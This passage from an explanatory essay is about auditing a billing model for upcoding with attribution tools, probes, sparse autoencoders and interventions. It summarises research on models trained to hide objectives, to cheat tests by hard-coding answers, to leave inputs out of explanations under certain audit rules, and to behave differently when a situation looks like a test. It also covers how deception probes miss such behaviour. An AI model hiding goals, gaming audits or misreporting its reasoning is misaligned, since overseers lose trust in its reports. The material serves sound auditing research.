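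The version that ignores the correlation is better for a fraud investigator checking whether the model uses the payment rate itself. The version that preserves it can help find a stand-in for the payment rate. If a hospital puts most patients with well-paying insurers on one ward, a model can favour those insurers by using only the ward. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives redlining, in which lenders used a person's neighbourhood in place of race, as an example of such substitution. But as the 0.05 shows, the same version can also make a legitimate model look suspicious, so the investigator needs to check its result against the patients' charts. An auditor who reports an attribution should state which version of SHAP produced it.

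An effect can also be split among the attributions of similar inputs. A record might contain the insurer's name, a contract number and the payment rate, which all carry much the same information. Each could receive a small attribution even if their combined influence is large. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that even nearly duplicate inputs can have dissimilar exact Shapley values. Adding up the attributions of all the payment-related inputs is safer than judging them one at a time.

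Finally, *Regional Explanations* (2026) shows that an input that matters can have an attribution of zero, because its effects in different combinations may cancel out. Suppose the payment rate raises the expected score from 0.40 to 0.50 when it comes first, but lowers it from 0.60 to 0.50 when it comes after the ward. These effects, +0.10 and −0.10, average to zero, but an auditor who looked at them separately would see that the model responds to the payment rate.

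### How much one explanation can show

Even an exact explanation of one bill may reveal very little about the model. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the possible models that fit what the auditor already knows, including the score for this patient. They call an explanation informative only if the models that remain possible after it are less flexible as a group.

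Rademacher complexity measures how flexible a group of models is. It is, in effect, how closely the best model in the group can match, on average, labels assigned to a set of records by coin toss. A very flexible group can match almost any pattern, so knowing that the hospital's model belongs to it does little to help predict how the model will score the next patient. The table shows some of the main results.

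| Explanation | Not informative if all the auditor knows is that the model is | Informative if the auditor knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Slope of the score near the record, which LIME approximates | Any smooth function | A smooth function whose slope is limited and changes slowly |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |

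A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a score. A deep enough tree can put every patient in a tiny group with its own score, so an explanation for one patient doesn't limit how the tree can score other patients, even if the provider is honest and the calculation is perfect. Collecting more explanations doesn't help if each one is uninformative.

Günther and colleagues suggest that the developer could either establish that the model is simple or show that an explanation changes little across a region of similar records. They find it hard to imagine that these explanations are suitable for audits or for the EU's AI Act without such information.

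That conclusion seems too pessimistic for a narrow fraud question. If the version of SHAP that ignores correlations gives the payment rate a value of 0.25, then the model must be using the payment rate, apart from sampling error. This rules out the claim an honest hospital would most like to make, that its model ignores the payment rate. The explanation may still be uninformative in the technical sense, because the models consistent with it may be as flexible as before, but the investigator has learned something important. The theory also concerns models of unlimited complexity, and Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much an explanation reveals about a model of realistic size.

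An attribution of zero is much weaker evidence, because effects can cancel and the model may use payment when scoring other bills. Explanation tools are therefore better at raising suspicion than at removing it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) similarly argues that post-hoc methods are structurally unable to certify that a model's reasoning is fair. A dishonest provider can also make post-hoc explanations look innocent, so an auditor should recode a sample of charts even when the explanations reveal nothing suspicious.

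### Requiring a readable model

An insurer or regulator could avoid many of these difficulties by insisting on a model that people can read. As Lundberg and Lee put it, "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations, which she described as "misleading and often wrong". If the billing model were a weighted sum of eight inputs, including the payment rate, anyone could see the weight given to the payment rate, and the vendor would have to justify it. That weight wouldn't depend on a choice of reference records, and managers would find it harder to claim they couldn't have known about it.

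A readable model can still overbill. If engineers train it on payment, it may learn to favour expensive billing codes for every patient. A weight on the hospital ward will look harmless to a reader who doesn't know which insurers' patients stay there. The apartment-price experiment also suggests that reviewers who can see a model's formula may correct its mistakes less.

Lower accuracy is the usual argument against readable models. In the credit data, the size of the loss depends heavily on how simple the model has to be. The lender's five-input model had a mean squared error about 18% higher than that of its unrestricted complex model, while the error of a weighted sum of all 518 variables was less than 3% higher. Most of the loss therefore came from leaving out variables, although few people would call a formula with 518 weights readable. A formula with 20 or 30 inputs might be a reasonable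 compromise, but Blattner and colleagues found that complex models with a summary still did better when they allowed ten or twenty inputs instead of five.

They also worked out when a regulator should prefer a simple model that it can read in full. Allowing a complex model and checking a summary of it is better for the regulator when:

error in summarising the disagreement < error in summarising the regulator's ideal model

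The lender and the regulator disagree to the extent that they would choose different predictions. The regulator should require a simple model when their interests differ greatly in ways that a short summary can't capture, or when a simple model already comes close to the regulator's ideal. In the latest version of their paper, Blattner and colleagues conclude that banning complex models is inefficient if the conflict is limited and complex models perform sufficiently better.

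The rule favours a complex billing model if its fault is to add a fixed amount to the score for well-paying insurers, because a summary that includes the payment rate would reveal most of the problem. It may favour a simple model if a complex one could benefit the hospital through hundreds of unrelated combinations of inputs. But the errors in the inequality are averages over all records. A fault that affects one bill in 10,000 barely changes them, so the rule can favour a complex model that contains a rare fraud.

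Accuracy also matters less to an insurer than the direction of the errors. The payment-trained model in the earlier example was 96% accurate, but all 800 of its errors favoured the hospital. A readable model that was right on 94% of the same 20,000 charts would make 1,200 errors. If half were too high and half too low, they would roughly cancel out in the insurers' total bill. The hospital might still fairly object that more patients would have the wrong diagnosis on their records.

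*Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of teaching slides from LMU Munich, recommends starting with a simple model and moving to a complex one only if the simple one performs too poorly. For billing, the vendor should have to show the improvement on charts that independent coders have coded, because a comparison based on past payments would reward overbilling. The hospital can then keep the simple model as a check. If the two models disagree on 1,000 charts and the complex one chooses the more expensive code on 900 of them, those 900 are the ones to recode first.

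This approach works only if the inputs are understandable. Much of the evidence for a diagnosis is in doctors' notes, and a neural network may have to turn the notes into the clinical severity score that the simple model uses. The weight on severity would then be easy to read, but the network could have learned to give higher severity scores to patients whose insurers pay more. An auditor would have to examine the network to learn how it produced those scores.

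## Inspecting the inside of neural networks and language models

Attribution tools are less helpful when the billing model is a language model that reads the doctors' notes and writes a code. A long chart contains thousands of words, and an auditor who divides the score among them learns little about how the model combined them. An auditor with white-box access can instead examine the numbers the model computes as it turns the chart into a code.

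A language model breaks the chart into short pieces of text (tokens) and turns each one into a list of perhaps several thousand numbers (activations). Dozens of layers then update these lists in turn, using the lists for earlier tokens, and the model computes the code from the final lists. A single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, so researchers look for patterns across many of them.

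### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one that recognises false codes, an auditor could take 1,000 charts that independent coders have recoded, run each through the billing model, and save the activations at the point where the model writes the code. The auditor labels each chart y = +1 if the code was false and y = −1 if it was correct, then trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. The billing model itself stays unchanged. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, calculates the score of a simple probe as:

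s = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d) / κ + b

Here h₁ to h_d are a token's activations at one layer, and κ is a fixed number that reflects their typical overall size. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimize the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)). This logarithm is small when the score has the same sign as the label and large when it doesn't. *Telling FIBS* fits a separate probe at each of six layers, from about a third to nine-tenths of the way through the network.

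The auditor gets one score for each chart and sends the charts with high scores to a human coder. How much the probe catches depends heavily on the threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents under pressure. The probe scored a randomly chosen run with falsification above a randomly chosen run without it about 98% of the time. But it caught only 56.8% of the runs with falsification when the threshold was set to raise a false alarm on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when the false alarm rate was set to 1%.

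Suppose a probe performed equally well on the 20,000 charts in the earlier example, of which 800 had false codes.

| False alarm rate | False codes flagged | Correct codes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 454 of 800 | 384 of 19,200 |
| 1% | 151 of 800 | 192 of 19,200 |

At the 2% setting, about 54% of the flagged charts have false codes, compared with 4% of all charts, so the probe would be a good way to choose which charts to recode but poor evidence against any single bill. If only two codes in 20,000 were false, the same probe would flag about 400 correct codes and find one of the two false ones. These figures are rough because *AgentDecept* counted false alarms per turn and detections per run. Its probe also read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model replayed transcripts from another, Gemini, so the result doesn't show that a model's own activations would reveal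 its falsification.

False alarms arise because a probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data. If most of the false codes came from the respiratory ward, the probe may learn to recognise respiratory patients. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that probes pick up spurious correlations and flag honest answers even in straightforward scenarios. They recommend matching the probe to a specific kind of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports failures when models were playing a role, and notes that many so-called deception probes are effectively trained as lie detectors. Such a probe might recognise a false code, but the code can be an innocent error.

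Probes can also miss deception, especially in a model that learned it from rewards, as a billing model trained on payments might. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports earlier research in which probes on such models averaged only 0.376 outside their own subject area, where guessing scores 0.5. The likely cause is that in honest examples the true answer is always the one the model is about to give, so a probe trained only on honest examples can learn to recognise either. When the model answers falsely, the probe may then rate the false answer as true. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive examples scored a perfect 1.0 in the study's own tests. An auditor should therefore include charts that the model is known to have upcoded in the probe's training examples.

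Inspecting the inside of a billing model won't help if the model never identifies which patients were severely ill, and training on payment does little to make it do so.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the auditor has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into a larger number of features, most of which are zero for any given token, without anyone specifying what the features should be. In its basic form it works in two steps:

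features: f = max(0, W h + b)

reconstruction: ĥ = V f + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise |h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the features). The first term penalises errors in copying the original activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. A person or another language model then reads the passages where each feature is strongest and labels it.

For a pneumonia chart, the auditor might see "supplemental oxygen", "chest infection" and "reimbursement rates" beside the tokens where those features were active. The last label looks suspicious, but the feature may not have affected the code. If the chart names an insurer known for paying well, the feature could be active in any model that has learned this about the insurer. The label may also be wrong, since it is based only on the passages that someone looked at.

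*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools can identify the information a model uses to make a decision. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions about records with ten fields. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields, and the researchers checked whether each tool's output could distinguish those fields from the rest. Signals from sparse autoencoders scored about 0.50, no better than chance. Gradient-based attribution, a white-box method that estimates how the output would respond to small changes in each field's internal representation, scored above 0.79. Many of the other tools mainly reflected which field they were reading and its value, so they revealed little about how the model reached its decision.

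### Interventions

An intervention tests whether a feature affects the output. The auditor runs a chart through the model, changes the feature partway through, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the resulting code with the original. In a hypothetical example, the model assigns code A to 1,000 doubtful pneumonia charts. Setting the "reimbursement rates" feature to zero switches 650 of them to code B, while doing the same to unrelated features of similar strength switches about 15. The model is then almost certainly using information that the feature carries.

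A feature that represents payment may also carry correlated information, such as the patient's age. Removing the feature removes both, so a change in the model's output might not be due to payment. Large changes can also push activations outside their normal range, causing mistakes the model would never make in use. One way to reduce this risk is to run the same chart under two insurers and copy one layer's activations from one run into the other, since both sets come from realistic charts.

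An auditor with black-box access can change the insurer's name in the notes. Intervening inside the network is more useful when the notes omit the name and the model infers the likely insurer from the patient's age, employer and address. The auditor could then remove the inferred insurer inside the network to test its effect, without listing every detail that might reveal the insurer.

Interventions can also produce false confessions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried to steer models towards honesty by adding to their activations the difference between those for honest and dishonest responses. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and investigators wasted time on these claims. An auditor should therefore treat a statement from a steered billing model as a lead to test on the unmodified model.

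### Audits of models with a hidden objective

Researchers test these methods by training a model to behave badly, then asking investigators who don't know the behaviour to find it. In the best-known example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated systems that score answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. This model is fairly similar to a billing model that exploits what insurers will accept.

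Four teams investigated the model. Three had its parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, tests of behaviour and searches of the training data, so the result is better evidence for the value of fuller access than for that of internal tools. The experiment also involved only one model and four teams.

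Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a test that researchers could repeat. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

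The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three requires looking at activations. Steering towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

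Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against admitting it, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the tools lowered average success by three to four percentage points. Models that had learned from demonstrations were harder to audit. The hospital's billing model may also be hard to audit, because it learns from examples of past bills. However, it may not have been trained to deny anything.

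One of the 14 behaviours is similar to a model treating insurers differently. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and no internal tool helped. But when the agent had the model write messages as if it were the user, many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

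Sparse autoencoders did help with another model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. They raised the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16, although some other tools reached 14 or 15. Relevant evidence wasn't always enough. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to tests. The autoencoder's features pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A better investigator might get more from the same tools.

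The later *Introspection Adapters* (2026) did slightly better by training an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. On the same 56 models, this method succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method in that study and 44% for the best white-box tool. Its lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for their best tool.

Zhong and colleagues trained 720 models that are closer to a billing model, because they make decisions from structured records. Some had learned to give true reasons for their decisions, some false reasons and some none. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest. The table shows the percentage of decisions the investigator predicted correctly.

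| Extra information | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is a refined form of gradient-based attribution, and circuit tracing tries to map the chain of features that leads to an output. Reading the models' stated reasons worked best when those reasons were true. Otherwise, only the gradient-based methods reliably helped, by about three to five points. An AI research agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 variants and improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

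A fraud investigator may benefit more than these figures suggest. Predicting every decision requires knowing a rule's exact thresholds, but an investigator mainly needs to know whether the rule uses the payment rate. When the models gave no reasons, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right fields from 61.6% to 78.4%. The investigators in this experiment also couldn't choose which ten records they saw, whereas a real auditor can, and could test directly for a payment effect by changing only the payer.

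In these benchmarks, some internal tools beat plain questioning by modest amounts and under certain conditions, but well-designed questioning did better on the 56 chat models. A language model that outputs only a billing code may be harder to audit by questioning, because its output contains no words to examine. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which planted biases in clinical models, black-box audits succeeded more often the more a model put its bias into words (a correlation of 0.79).

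Results for planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviour that develops by itself, a doubt raised in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant behaviours changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make those behaviours easier to find. They cite a study in which comparing a model's activations before and after such training revealed the subject of the training much better than questioning the model did. If a vendor has retrained the billing model on payment data, an auditor with both versions could try the same comparison.

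### What a model's stated reasons can show

A language model can also explain the code it assigns, such as "severe pneumonia, because the patient needed oxygen overnight". This explanation is another output of the model, and training may have made it persuasive without making it accurate. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, false reasons left the investigator slightly worse off than no reasons. The auditor should therefore test the stated reasons, for instance by changing the oxygen reading and seeing whether the code changes.

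Checking every claim takes many queries, so an auditor may decide to test only the inputs that the model describes as important. In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, showed that this rewards leaving important inputs out. In their setup, a model reports a number p between 0 and 1 for how much each input influenced its answer. The auditor changes the input n times, counts how often the answer changes, and penalises the model by the squared difference between the report and the result. If the input's true influence is Δ, the average penalty when the auditor checks it is:

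(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The second term comes from chance variation in a small number of tests. Suppose changing the insurer changes the code half the time and the auditor runs three tests. A truthful report of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.083, and a false report of 0 receives 0.333. Telling the truth is therefore better if the auditor is equally likely to check the input either way. But if the auditor checks inputs in proportion to their reported importance, the auditor never checks an input reported as 0, so the false report receives no penalty.

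Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chose the report with the best expected score. Under proportional checking, it reported 36.9% of factors as having no influence when they had some. When the auditor reserved 10% of the checks for factors chosen without regard to the report, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful, with no increase in the total number of checks. Offering a bonus for reporting more factors led the agent to exaggerate the influence of factors that had no effect.

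The 10% reserve removes the incentive to suppress everything, but it doesn't fully guarantee truthful reporting. The researchers proved that truthful reporting beats reporting zero for every factor once the reserve exceeds a small threshold, but they relied on simulations to rule out partial distortions. They also tested five commercial language models. When the instructions listed the expected payoff of each report, the models overwhelmingly suppressed factors under proportional checking and reported truthfully when checks didn't depend on the report. Without those payoffs listed, the models responded much less to the incentive.

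Current models may therefore rarely develop this strategy on their own, but a vendor could still train a model on the results of past audits, which might produce the same behavior. An insurer can guard against this by always testing the payment rate, the insurer and the ward on some charts, even if the model's explanation doesn't mention them. Testing one input at a time can still miss an effect that appears only when two inputs change together.

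### How far the methods reach

By late 2026, developers were using tools that inspect a model's internals in their own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator with such tools review audit transcripts of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge then scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the readouts showed the model treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more required a connection to a concrete choice the model made, and 43% of transcripts reached it. This standard sensibly separates a feature that is merely present from one that matters. But cheema objects that Anthropic said little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The same problem would arise with a medical billing model that assigned codes more carefully whenever a chart looked like part of an audit.

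Outside evaluators don't yet regard the available evidence as enough to rule out hidden problems. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it would very probably have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies its developers didn't intend, in its models. It based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of the actual training and an assessment of the finished models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, responded in October 2026 with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't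 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, though it made no redactions. The review concerned catastrophic harm, but the objection also applies to billing fraud. An inspection that finds nothing is reassuring only if the method would have found an existing problem. An auditor could test this by training a copy of the billing model to upcode for one insurer, then asking investigators to find the upcoding without telling them which copy has it.

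Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks these methods can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Insurers can check billing codes against patients' charts, so they need tools for inspecting a model's internals mainly to explain overbilling they have already found, or to look for rare faults that a sample would miss.

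No published study appears to have tested probes, sparse autoencoders or interventions on a model that commits billing fraud, so it is unknown how well any of these tools would work on a hospital's model. The falsifying agents in *AgentDecept* are the closest match in behavior, the biased clinical models are the closest in subject matter, and the models that Zhong and colleagues trained are the closest in the form of the decision.

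### A cause without an intent

If an auditor finds a feature that is active when an insurer pays well, and removing it switches hundreds of bills from code A to code B, that is good evidence that the feature is a cause of the code A bills. Such evidence could help answer Bathaee's worry that opaque models defeat the legal tests of causation.

Finding a "payment-seeking" feature wouldn't show that anyone wanted the false codes, because the same feature could develop whether managers asked for inflated bills or engineers used payment data for convenience. The auditor chose the name for a pattern of numbers, and it makes the pattern sound like a motive.

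The feature can still help an investigator decide where to look for evidence of intent. If it has no effect in the January version of the model but a large effect in the March version, the investigator can focus on who approved the retraining in between and what they knew about its objective.
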